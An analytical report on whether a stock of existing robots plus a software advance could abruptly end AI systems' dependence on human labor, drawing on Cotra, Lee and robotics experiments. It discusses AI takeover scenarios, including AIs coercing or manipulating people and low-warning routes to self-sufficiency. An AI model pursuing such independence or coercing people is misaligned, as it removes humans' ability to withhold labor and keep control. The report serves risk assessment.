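# Robot hardware overhang and the sudden end of the physical-labor bottleneck

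## The argument and its background

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. People mine the quartz that becomes silicon, tend the chip factories, keep the power plants going and replace the parts that fail in data centers. If all these people stopped working, the machines would stop too, some within hours and the rest as spare parts ran out. The physical-labor bottleneck is the limit that this work, which only people can now do, places on what AI systems can do without them.

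A robot hardware overhang is a stock of robots whose bodies could do much more work than their present software lets them do. If a large overhang already exists, one advance in software could put those robots to work and end much of AI's dependence on human physical labor abruptly and with little warning. The usual accounts of how this bottleneck might end are slower, because they involve a long period in which factories build millions of new robots.

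A hypothetical factory has two hundred robot arms. Each arm repeats one motion that an engineer programmed months ago, taking a part from exactly the same spot, welding it or setting it down, and swinging back. People do the work that varies, such as loading parts, clearing jams, pushing cables into housings, and reprogramming the arms when the product changes. One night the owner installs a new control program without buying any new machines. In the morning the same arms take mixed parts out of a bin, detect a slipped part and try again from another angle, and switch to a different product when a manager types a request.

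*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes factories and warehouses as the places where robots already work at large scale and where the limits of programmed automation show most clearly. It also describes a hope that better AI could check each work cycle, diagnose jams, and give a whole fleet new tasks when production changes. According to Deloitte, Amazon recently deployed its millionth robot and uses a single model, DeepFleet, to coordinate its robots' movement. But DeepFleet manages traffic, and the overnight factory needs machines that learn new manual skills.

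### Human labor as a check on AI takeover

The argument matters most to people who worry about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems with aims of their own gain lasting control over human affairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the wider term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation.

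Much of that debate concerns mental abilities such as planning, deception and finding loopholes in tests. AI's dependence on human physical labor is a different kind of safeguard, because it would hold even against a system that could outwit everybody. Data centers still need people to supply electricity, cooling and parts, and those people could, in principle, withhold their work if they noticed a takeover under way.

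Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) gives the clearest definition of what it would take to escape this dependence. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to constantly repair the power infrastructure and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources.

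Cotra's definition requires that people have actually handed work over to machines, not only that machines could do it. Suppose an AI system could run a power plant through robots, but people still run all the plants when they die. The AI would then have to build and place its robots while the grid was failing, and Cotra thinks it might struggle to do this. A stock of capable robots already in place would shorten this step.

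Cotra argues that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. Their dependence on human labor is therefore a fairly firm check on extinction but a weaker one on takeover. She finds it plausible that AI systems could robustly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and they could manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked.

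The number of people AIs still need matters, not only whether it has reached zero. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, Cotra proposes weaker milestones on the way to full self-sufficiency. They are based on how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those people must be specialists or could be anyone following an AI's instructions. She argues that it makes a real difference to threat modeling whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She guesses that it is tens of millions today, and would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and track the figure over time.

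The number of workers needed matters because small groups are easier to control. If the work took only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Nobody could secretly force tens of millions of miners, electricians and technicians to keep working. Lee doubts that the number can fall that far without robots that can do nearly everything people can, because the work is spread across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, someone has to be at that mine.

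If AI systems depend on ten million people, the low end of Cotra's guess, machines that replaced nine in ten of them would still leave a million. Getting down to 10,000 would require replacing 999 in every 1,000. A robot advance could therefore be enormous commercially and still leave AI systems dependent on more people than anyone could plausibly coerce.

Cotra has since proposed a second measure of dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It asks how much output a sector would lose if all its people left. Today every major sector would lose all of it, since tractors and harvesters do not farm by themselves. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything without people, however badly. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow a sector more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the humans left. Self-sufficiency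 requires much less than supremacy. This makes the overhang argument easier to support, because slow and clumsy robots might be enough to keep AI systems running even while no sensible business would choose the robots over human staff.

Forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ widely. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, and his median forecast is fifty years. They disagree partly about whether today's robots lack good hardware or good software, and the overhang argument starts from the same question.

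### From idle chips to idle robots

The idea of an overhang comes from computing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how fast an AI of roughly human ability might become far more capable. He treated the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Recalcitrance is low when a large supply of something useful is already available. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion, gives two examples in its summary of Bostrom's chapter. A capable AI might quickly read the whole internet and gain from everything people have written, and a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

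AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the standard definition of a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as there is one powerful AI, there are probably a great many. The same idea is also called "compute overhang", which is a better name when the discussion also involves robots. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first and the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AIs remain rare.

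With present methods, a compute overhang arises almost automatically, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy, and the training hardware is free for other work once training ends. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a model with human-level general ability could run around a million copies of it at once.

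In the robot version of the argument, the program is a robot policy, meaning software, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings and an instruction into motor commands. The idle processors correspond to the robot arms and vehicles already in factories and warehouses. A developer who finished a good enough policy would already have machines to run it on, just as the developer of a powerful AI model already has chips.

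The comparison between robots and AI hardware is weaker than it looks, first because the two stocks come about differently. Training an AI model requires hardware that can later run many copies of it, but no such mechanism supplies robots. Car plants have robot arms because they needed to weld cars, and any surplus ability in the arms is a by-product. Poor software may even keep the stock of robots small. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, one of a series of posts on growth after the automation of labor, points out that there is little reason to build a body that software cannot yet use, so general-purpose bodies have hardly been worth making. The current boom in humanoid robots is a counterexample, since manufacturers are now building bodies ahead of the software.

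Robots are also far less interchangeable than chips, and they take longer to make. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats them as a case of scarce hardware. Developers can run millions of copies of a powerful AI in parallel once they have trained it, but factories will need years to make millions of humanoid robots after engineers have perfected one. Under the overhang argument, perfected humanoids would still take that long, but waiting for them may be unnecessary because imperfect machines that already exist could do much of the work.

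Two objections to the compute overhang also apply to robots with little change. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* thought that the overhangs Bostrom described had probably been used up already and were in any case one-off events. A robot overhang would also be a one-off, because once the idle capacity was in use, further growth would depend on factories again. The other objection is that a slightly worse program would arrive slightly before any breakthrough and use part of the same idle hardware. An overhang therefore gives a sudden jump only if the software jumps past some threshold of usefulness, and otherwise the hardware goes into use gradually.

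### The kinds of robot

Researchers do not agree on a definition of a robot, but Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2023) reports a rough consensus that a robot is, at minimum, a human-made physical entity that can sense itself or the world around it and can create physical effects on that world. Five kinds of robot are relevant to this report.

- An industrial arm is a jointed machine, usually fixed in one place, that moves a gripper, welding torch or other tool with more force and precision than a human arm.
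- A wheeled robot carries goods across a floor, as in Amazon's warehouses, and some models also have an arm.
- A quadruped walks on four legs and mostly carries cameras and other sensors to places that need inspection.
- A humanoid has roughly the shape of a person, so that it can use the doors, tools and controls that people use.
- A drone flies, and in warehouses it may scan the stock on high shelves.

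Cars and excavators that drive themselves also meet the minimum definition.

### The five premises

The argument breaks down into five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The bodies are good enough. Many robots are software-limited: they fail at tasks that their bodies could perform under a better controller.
2. There are many of them. The installed base, meaning all robots of a given kind now in place and in working order, is large enough to matter.
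3. New software can reach them. A large share are controllable robots, which can receive software or commands over a network and have the sensors and motors to act on them.
4. The software could arrive suddenly, with robot policies going from poor to good faster than people could react.
5. The result would replace enough of the people now needed to bring their number down to a level that matters for AI takeover.

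The following sections test the premises in this order. No published work appears to state all five, although several writers have argued for one or more of them.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5* comes closest to this argument. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can automate essentially all work a person could do remotely. It argues that industrial arms are still limited to repetitive motions because they cannot sense and respond to their surroundings intelligently. Everything has to be planned in advance, and fitting an arm into a production line costs several times as much as the arm. An AGI, it argues, could greatly widen the range of tasks worth giving to the same arms without substantial changes to them. This is one of the strongest statements of the first premise as it applies to factory work.

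But the post contradicts the overhang argument on the number of robots. It states that there are "nowhere near enough robot bodies" to automate today's production, and it predicts that this shortage will delay growth by several years. If AGI arrived in 2036, millions of robots might already be at work. Industrial growth from there could be very fast, but it would still be continuous with growth that was already quick, so the physical-labor bottleneck would not end suddenly.

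Cotra makes a conditional version of the argument. She tells Lee that if AI brains were good enough to operate the bodies that exist today, AI systems "may actually have many bodies to operate", since manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids a year and output is growing. Elsewhere she puts more weight on building new robots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI and other large risks, she suggests that AIs better than any human expert at remote work could use human labor to build robot bodies for themselves, and could perhaps run the whole process of making more AIs within a year or two. In the newsletter post on adequacy, too, the main tasks left after AI research is automated are rollout and making enough "actuators", the motors and other parts that let a machine act on the world. A large stock of existing robots would reduce the manufacturing left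 to do.

The claims about reach and suddenness both appear in an essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024). He describes one strategy for spreading robots widely, which is to build only software, an "almighty brain" good enough that every maker of robot hardware asks for access. He also reminds researchers who think general-purpose robots are decades away that ChatGPT seemed to arrive overnight, and he expects the same in robotics. Neither point is evidence yet, since the first is a business plan that works only if manufacturers choose to connect their machines, and the second is an analogy.

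Other writers reject parts of the case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names control and cost as the two main barriers to dextrous, autonomous robots, and a better control policy directly removes only the first. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* goes further, arguing that even the best possible learning algorithm for current hardware would not enable robots to do everything people can. Partial automation can also save very little, which is a problem for the fifth premise. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) argues that a factory that automates 70 percent of its tasks still needs its full human infrastructure, from break rooms to shift schedules, for the remaining 30 percent. It estimates that factories can do without people only once they automate somewhere between 90 and 98 percent of tasks, depending on the industry. The paper is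 about where firms put their factories, but AI systems trying to do without people would face the same difficulty.

The main alternative to the overhang argument is the view that newly built robots will quickly end the physical-labor bottleneck. *How quickly could robots scale up* gives a rough estimate that converted car factories could produce a billion robots a year in under five years. Either route could end the bottleneck, but they differ in warning time, the time between a signal that observers notice and the end of the bottleneck. A company that converts a car plant orders machinery, hires workers and signs battery contracts, all of which outsiders can count. Installing new software on existing robots leaves far fewer traces.

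## Whether robot bodies are good enough for better software

The first premise of the overhang argument is that software, rather than hardware, limits what many robots can do, but watching a robot fail does not show which is at fault. A gripper may drop a cup because its fingers are too weak or because its program closed them a moment late, and the two failures look the same.

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's failure comes from its body or its software. A person takes over from the program and controls the same body remotely, moment by moment. If the program fails to put a cup on a shelf but a skilled operator succeeds, the fingers were good enough. If the operator also drops the cup, the cause could be the fingers, the operator or the equipment that connects them. The operator's performance is therefore a lower bound on what the body can do.

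Let A be the robot's success rate under its own program and T its success rate under a skilled operator. The shortfall is 1 − A, and the operator removes T − A of it without any change to the hardware, so

software's share of the shortfall ≥ (T − A) ÷ (1 − A)

The share is "at least" this much because another controller might do better than the person did.

*SAPS* (2026) provides numbers for the formula from an experiment with a single robot arm running π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The arm succeeded in 50 percent of attempts to pick up and place an object, 25 percent of attempts to close a drawer and 5 percent of attempts to open a cabinet, an average of about 27 percent. When an expert shared control with the policy, average success rose to 93 or 98 percent, depending on how their commands were combined. Software therefore accounts for at least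 nine-tenths of the shortfall on these three tasks. The policy's help to the expert does not weaken this result, because the arm was the same with and without the expert.

People have long used this reasoning informally. In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* one participant pointed out that teleoperated robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room. He argued that if a cheap AI program could operate such a robot as well as a person can after the same practice, manufacturers would build billions of them within a few years. Others replied that affordable robots are fragile, slow and expensive to maintain, and that people remain cheaper for many jobs. Both sides could be right, because a robot that can do a task when teleoperated may not be able to do it cheaply for years.

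### The case for good bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are not very useful because they have bad bodies or bad brains. Cotra leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars, though she allows that the robots' thumbs may lack dexterity or their hands may provide too little touch information. Lee thinks the bodies fall short in their hands and endurance.

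Some roboticists go further than Cotra. Russ Tedrake of MIT says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that today's hardware is "exceptional" and that people who blame it are making excuses. His evidence is that people can do a great deal with current robots when they control them remotely.

The longest record of this kind comes from places people cannot go. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Binder concludes that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work, and that control has been the expensive part. A remote machine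 with a full-time operator saves no labor, so companies paid for one only where a worker could not go.

These cases show that machines can do skilled work, but they are weaker evidence about the machines now in factories, because engineers built the manipulators and surgical robots for particular jobs, often at great cost. Binder's forecast that an automated economy could double its output about once a year depends on building new machinery, so it does not require existing machines to be good.

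Binder's other example is more useful here because the hardware is so crude. Amputees farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, a pair of rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. He argues that intelligence and patience must therefore make up for a great deal of missing dexterity, and that robot hands are already better than the hook. The comparison slightly overstates what the hook itself can do, because its wearer moves it with a living arm and shoulder that feel weight and resistance, and often has a second hand to help.

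Robots may also need hands less than people do. Binder notes that factories demand dexterity because engineers designed every process around human workers, and that a robot could carry a tool on its arm instead of gripping the handle. *SwapBot* (2026) tested a version of this with 12 operators at three skill levels, who each attempted every task ten times. They worked faster, succeeded more often and reported less effort with interchangeable tools attached to the arm than with a general teleoperation tool.

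Simple grippers can also do delicate work. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), operators used a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers to take a marker out of its holder, pull off the cap and lay the pen at a marked spot on a sheet of paper. With the best control system tested, they succeeded in all 40 attempts. They also poured 100 millilitres of water from one cup to another without a spill in all 40 attempts.

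### Teleoperated robots against bare hands

In the same experiments, robots were much slower than human hands. People did ten household tasks, including folding a towel, opening a box and scooping rice, 40 times with their bare hands and 40 times with each of four teleoperation systems. With bare hands, they took 7 to 23 seconds and succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts. With a virtual-reality system, they succeeded in 68 to 85 percent. The best system matched the success rate of bare hands but took 31 to 174 seconds.

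Speeds vary widely in other comparisons. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) tested people on a task with an eye-surgery instrument, which they moved by hand or through a robot. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025), from a robot's maker, timed an expert operator on a tabletop task and on a longer job of opening two drawers, sorting four items into them and closing them.

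| Task | Time against bare hands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop task, expert operator | 1.3 times | *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* |
| Drawer task, expert operator | 1.4 times | *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* |
| Eye-surgery instrument, fourth attempt | 3 times | *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* |
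| Ten household tasks, best system | 3.7 to 9.2 times | *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* |
| Ten household tasks, virtual reality | 5.8 to 17 times | *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* |

The maker's figures are the most favorable, and they cover two tasks the maker chose. Even on those tasks, inexperienced operators were far slower than the expert. The people in the eye-surgery study were still learning, as shown by the gap shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt. Their robot-held instrument also travelled a path about a quarter shorter than the hand-held one, but moved at roughly a quarter of the speed.

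A machine that works day and night can be several times slower than a person and still be useful, so most of these slowdowns would be acceptable. A machine seventeen times slower would probably be too slow for any job with a deadline.

### The case against: touch and hands

Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against today's humanoids in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and two models of factory humanoid. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

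Humanoid companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write fluent text from huge collections of examples. Brooks argues that in each case, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for instance, inherited decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no established way to record a touch, store it, send it and play it back. Brooks therefore thinks companies that train robots on video of human hands are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect.

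He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks believes that robots will need a kind of touch sensing that no laboratory has yet built, and he expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

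Much of this argument is about learning, and a shortage of training data would not make the bodies any worse. Only the claim about missing sensors counts against the first premise. The match experiment is weaker evidence against it than Brooks suggests, because the woman did light the match, only more slowly. Roughly the same thing happens to people who work through a robot. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and most robots can sense much less than that.

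A reader raised a related objection with Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and picking out the right object by feel, a task in which a camera outside the pocket can't substitute for touch.

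The gripper with two parallel jaws dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work.

Inference Magazine compares human and robot hands using figures from an article in the newsletter Construction Physics. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while a hand from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has 94 sensors. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a research model, can carry only 4, while an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more in each hand.

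The receptor count comes from Johansson's 1979 work and is not disputed, but Robonaut 2 flew to the International Space Station in 2011, so its hand is a poor guide to current designs. Sensor counts also don't capture the abilities of a newer kind of fingertip, in which a small camera films how a soft skin deforms. According to *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* in Communications of the ACM, these fingertips can resolve shapes of 0.03 to 0.1 millimetres, whereas a person can feel two points as separate only when they are about 3 millimetres apart. The best of them also estimate light forces more finely than people do.

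The same article still places whole robot hands well behind human ones, because nobody has covered a full hand in durable skin of this quality or combined the sensing with strong, fast fingers. Research hands press with a few dozen newtons at each fingertip, while people can pinch with 70 to 100. But the plain two-fingered gripper in the household experiments closes with up to 140 newtons, and industrial arms have long been stronger than human ones. Most of the evidence that robot bodies aren't good enough therefore concerns humanlike hands.

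Better software for robot hands may have to wait for better hardware, as it did for walking robots. Sangbae Kim, an MIT engineer, told Quanta Magazine that researchers had tried reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, on walking robots long before it worked. Robots with conventional motors broke whenever the program made a mistake. The method became practical only with new electric motors that absorb impacts and give way under load.

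### Batteries, wear and repair

Lee's second objection would stand even if robot hands were perfect. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. He argues that nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. These numbers are illustrative, but his main example, Starship's delivery robots, is real. The robots, which are boxes on wheels, seemed to work well when he visited them six years earlier, but they have spread slowly since. He suspects that maintenance and thin margins are part of the reason.

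Repair matters more to self-sufficient AI than to a business, because the robots would have to do it themselves. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before something breaks. If another robot can fix it in 10 hours, repairs take a tenth of the fleet's labor. If the repair takes 100 hours, they take all of it. A robot that is five times slower than a mechanic turns a four-hour repair into a twenty-hour one, so slowness multiplies the labor lost to breakdowns. Some factory also has to keep making spare parts.

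Lee concedes that if AI systems needed only a thousand robot bodies, they could get by with ones that broke down every week. He also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

The objection also depends on the kind of robot. An industrial arm draws power from the wall and stands on a fixed base, so it cannot fall over. Humanoids have to carry their batteries and keep their balance, and a fall can damage them and injure people nearby. Brooks advises keeping three metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks. He explains that doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and therefore the energy in a fall, by about eight. So humanoids, which could take over the widest range of human work, are also the robots whose endurance is most in doubt.

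### How far to trust the test

Teleoperation experiments are short, so they can show that a robot is able to insert a bolt, but not whether it will still be able to after months of work. The household study included two-minute pauses between sets of 40 attempts, partly to keep the equipment from overheating. Its success rates are for arms in good condition with technicians nearby, not for the same arms after a year of continuous work.

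The experiments can also overstate what a robot body can do, because some of the ability comes from equipment around it. Operators in the household study watched through cameras at the front, left and right, as well as on the arms' wrists. An arm in a car plant may have no camera. The lower bound therefore applies to the arm and cameras together, and a factory without cameras would need to install some before new software could do the same work.

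Most of the other errors make bodies look worse than they are. Operators feel little or nothing through the robot, so they move slowly and check everything by eye. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) gave nine people a device that passes a robot's touch signals back to the operator. Success rates rose by 2 to 16 percentage points on all six tasks, although four took longer. In the household study, operators using the same robot arms scooped soybeans successfully in 27 of 40 attempts with the virtual-reality system and 39 of 40 with the best system, which made the controls harder to push when a movement resembled past failures. An experimenter with only the virtual-reality system would have blamed the arms for failures caused by the controls.

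In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), fifteen volunteers directed an ultrasound scan remotely, once through a robot arm and once through another person who held the probe and followed their guidance. Overall completion times differed by only 1.8 percent. Using a person instead of the robot made the scan no faster, so any delay in this task did not come from the robot. However, the human follower pressed more lightly and steadily, which matters to the patient.

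The largest correction comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*. They tested a robot arm with a five-fingered hand on seven hard tasks, 15 times each, including turning a screwdriver and changing a light bulb. Two standard methods, which copy the positions of the operator's fingers onto the robot's, succeeded in 6 percent and 0 percent of attempts. A third, which adds a learned model of how to handle objects, also failed every time.

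Then they put a different program between the person and the hand. The operator indicated where the fingertips and the object should go, and the program, which had learned by trial and error in simulation, worked out how to push, roll and regrip the object to get it there. Average success rose to 75 percent with the same hand. Anyone who ran the teleoperation test with the usual equipment would have wrongly concluded that this hand could hardly ever turn a screwdriver.

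The program needs separate training for each object, and the system relies on motion-capture cameras to track the operator's hand and the object. But Li and colleagues trained robot policies on 50 demonstrations per task, and these completed shortened versions of three tasks without an operator in 40 to 73 percent of attempts. The hand had this ability before the program existed, so an overhang can be larger than the best available operator can show.

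A program can also outperform the operator. *SLIM* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm that had to find and pick up objects. The robot's learned controller was faster and more accurate than human teleoperators, who misjudged distances through a single camera, grew tired and sometimes overloaded the motors. In such a case T is smaller than A, and the formula gives no information about the body.

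Comparisons across these studies are rough because each team chooses its own tasks. The World Economic Forum's *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (2026) says that robotics has no shared standard for dexterity, and it presents DexBench, a benchmark that starts from tasks that manufacturing, logistics and service customers need done. Until something like it is widely used, whether robot bodies are good enough has to be judged task by task.

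### Three tasks

**Moving boxes.** Software is the main limit here, at least for robots on wheels or a fixed base. Suction cups already lift cartons and parcels in large numbers, and Brooks notes that packaging has changed to suit them. In the tests for *JOIN* (2026), an expert using full teleoperation succeeded in all five trials of each of four two-handed tasks, one of which was lifting a box. The sample is small, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Robots lack the ability to cope with mixed loads, crushed corners and misplaced stacks.

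Hardware is more of a limit when loads are heavy or the terrain is difficult. The arms in the household study can carry at most 3.5 kilograms, so they could not load a truck with heavy cartons whatever software they ran. A robot needs legs to carry boxes upstairs, and the engineers behind two leading humanoids both told Quanta Magazine that their machines could not yet handle every staircase and doorway reliably. Even with perfect software, a humanoid's battery might not last a whole shift of carrying boxes.

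**Plugging in a cable** is harder because the last few millimetres depend on force. The plug has to slide sideways until it lines up with the socket, then go in without jamming. The closest published experiments use rigid pegs and pipes. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), operators picked up a peg every time but inserted it in only 52 percent of attempts with one control method and 64 percent with another. These figures are lower bounds on what the hardware can do, because the operators had little practice.

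A policy that works well on one robot arm can fail on another of the same model. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports a policy, trained on 120 teleoperated demonstrations, that inserted a pipe in 93 percent of attempts, so the arm was capable of the job. On a second arm of the same model, the same policy succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts because the two arms differed. A different base policy, trained with 50 further demonstrations on the second arm, reached only 30 percent.

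Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm act as if it had a soft spring in one direction and a stiff one in another, as inserting a plug requires. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that this classical method works but needs detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings. Newer learned policies mostly control position, and the video and demonstrations they train on contain few of the force signals they would need. Software is therefore the larger limit for an arm that can measure force, but one that can't needs new parts as well. Unlike a peg, a plug has a cable that bends and pulls on it, which makes insertion harder.

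**Replacing a part inside a chip-making machine.** Lee expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain partly because machines sometimes need fixing. This makes repair one of the tasks that would keep AI systems dependent on people the longest. No published experiment appears to have tried replacing such a part with a general-purpose teleoperated robot.

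Parts of the job look possible. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports that one experienced operator took over a bolting robot by remote control and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The eye-surgery comparison shows that people can make very fine movements through a robot if they have a suitable instrument and enough time. But a technician may have to reach behind a panel, find a connector by touch and seat a delicate part without scratching it or contaminating the machine. Much like Brooks's pocket example, this requires the thin, strong, sensitive fingers that robots still lack. Part of the problem is that electric actuators become much less useful as they shrink. Inference Magazine describes work on a new gripping material meant for finger joints and semiconductor assembly, funded by the British research agency ARIA.

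Knowledge is a separate obstacle. Lee points out that thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a specific machine needs and what goes wrong without them, and that much of this isn't in textbooks. Cotra expects that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that capable systems will learn it by trial and error. Either would improve the robot's software without changing its hardware.

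The robot's body is probably the first limit on this third task, though the evidence is thin. Engineers could get around that limit by redesigning the machines so that a simple gripper can swap their parts, similar to the bigger knobs Lee imagines. But that would mean rebuilding some of the world's most complicated equipment, and an overhang is supposed to make such slow industrial work unnecessary.

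## How many robots there are and how much work they could do

The overhang argument depends on there being many robots that could do more with better software. No organisation counts every robot in the world, but the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, has the most complete count for factories. It counts industrial robots, which it defines as automatically controlled, reprogrammable machines that move tools or objects along three or more axes. Most of these are robot arms. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million were in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier.

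IFR separately counts professional service robots, which do jobs for businesses such as carrying goods, cleaning floors and serving guests. It publishes their yearly sales but not the number in use. IFR (2026) put 2025 sales at almost 250,000, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

Neither count covers quadrupeds, drones or household machines separately. Denain and Rivière (2026), of the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimated how many of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Humanoid numbers change fastest, and the newest come from the market-research firm Counterpoint Research. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the firm's total for the first nine months of 2026 that December, in *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

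| Kind of robot | What the figure covers | Number | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | In operation, 2025 | 5 million | IFR, September 2026 |
| Industrial robots | Installations in 2025 | Over 600,000 | IFR, September 2026 |
| Professional service robots | Sales in 2025 | Almost 250,000 | IFR, September 2026 |
| Humanoids | Production in 2025 | About 16,000 | Denain and Rivière, April 2026 |
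| Humanoids | Shipments, January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 | IT之家, December 2026 |
| Quadrupeds | Production in 2025 | About 81,000 | Denain and Rivière, April 2026 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | Production in 2025 | About 33 million | Denain and Rivière, April 2026 |
| Drones | Production in 2025 | About 16 million | Denain and Rivière, April 2026 |

Only the first row gives an installed base, the figure the overhang argument depends on. The others give one year's output or less. The stock of industrial arms grew by roughly 410,000 while factories installed more than 600,000, so about 190,000 old arms must have left service. That is around 4 percent of the stock, so arms stay in use for a long time. Factories have installed more than 500,000 a year since 2021, so a little under half of today's arms were probably installed before then.

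The installed base of humanoids and quadrupeds can only be estimated roughly. Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production was doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. If it had always grown at that rate, manufacturers would have made 16,000 in 2025, 4,000 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2023, for a total of about 21,000 including earlier years. Adding the 38,000 shipped in 2026 gives about 60,000 by the end of September. The same method, with their ten-month doubling time for quadrupeds, gives about 140,000 by the end of 2025. Both totals include robots that have since broken.

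Production at AgiBot, a large Shanghai manufacturer, suggests that the humanoid total is about right. The company had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The market researchers' figures for its shipments in 2025, the first half of 2026 and the third quarter add up to about 19,500.

Wheeled service robots are harder to count. IFR's figures show about 450,000 sold in 2024 and 2025 combined. IFR (2025) explains that the federation invites more than 900 companies to report their sales and fills gaps through desk research. This method might miss companies that build robots for their own warehouses. Amazon's million robots equal more than eight years of worldwide transport robot sales at the 2025 rate, so IFR's figures probably miss much of that fleet.

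### Why the humanoid counts disagree

In its first count of humanoids, published in 2026, IFR found about 7,000 sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Other estimates are roughly twice as high. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, as TechNode (2026) reported in January. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same figure as Denain and Rivière, 16,000. Global Times cites a figure from the news agency Xinhua of 14,400 from Chinese makers alone, which it describes as about 80% of the world total. That would make the total about 18,000.

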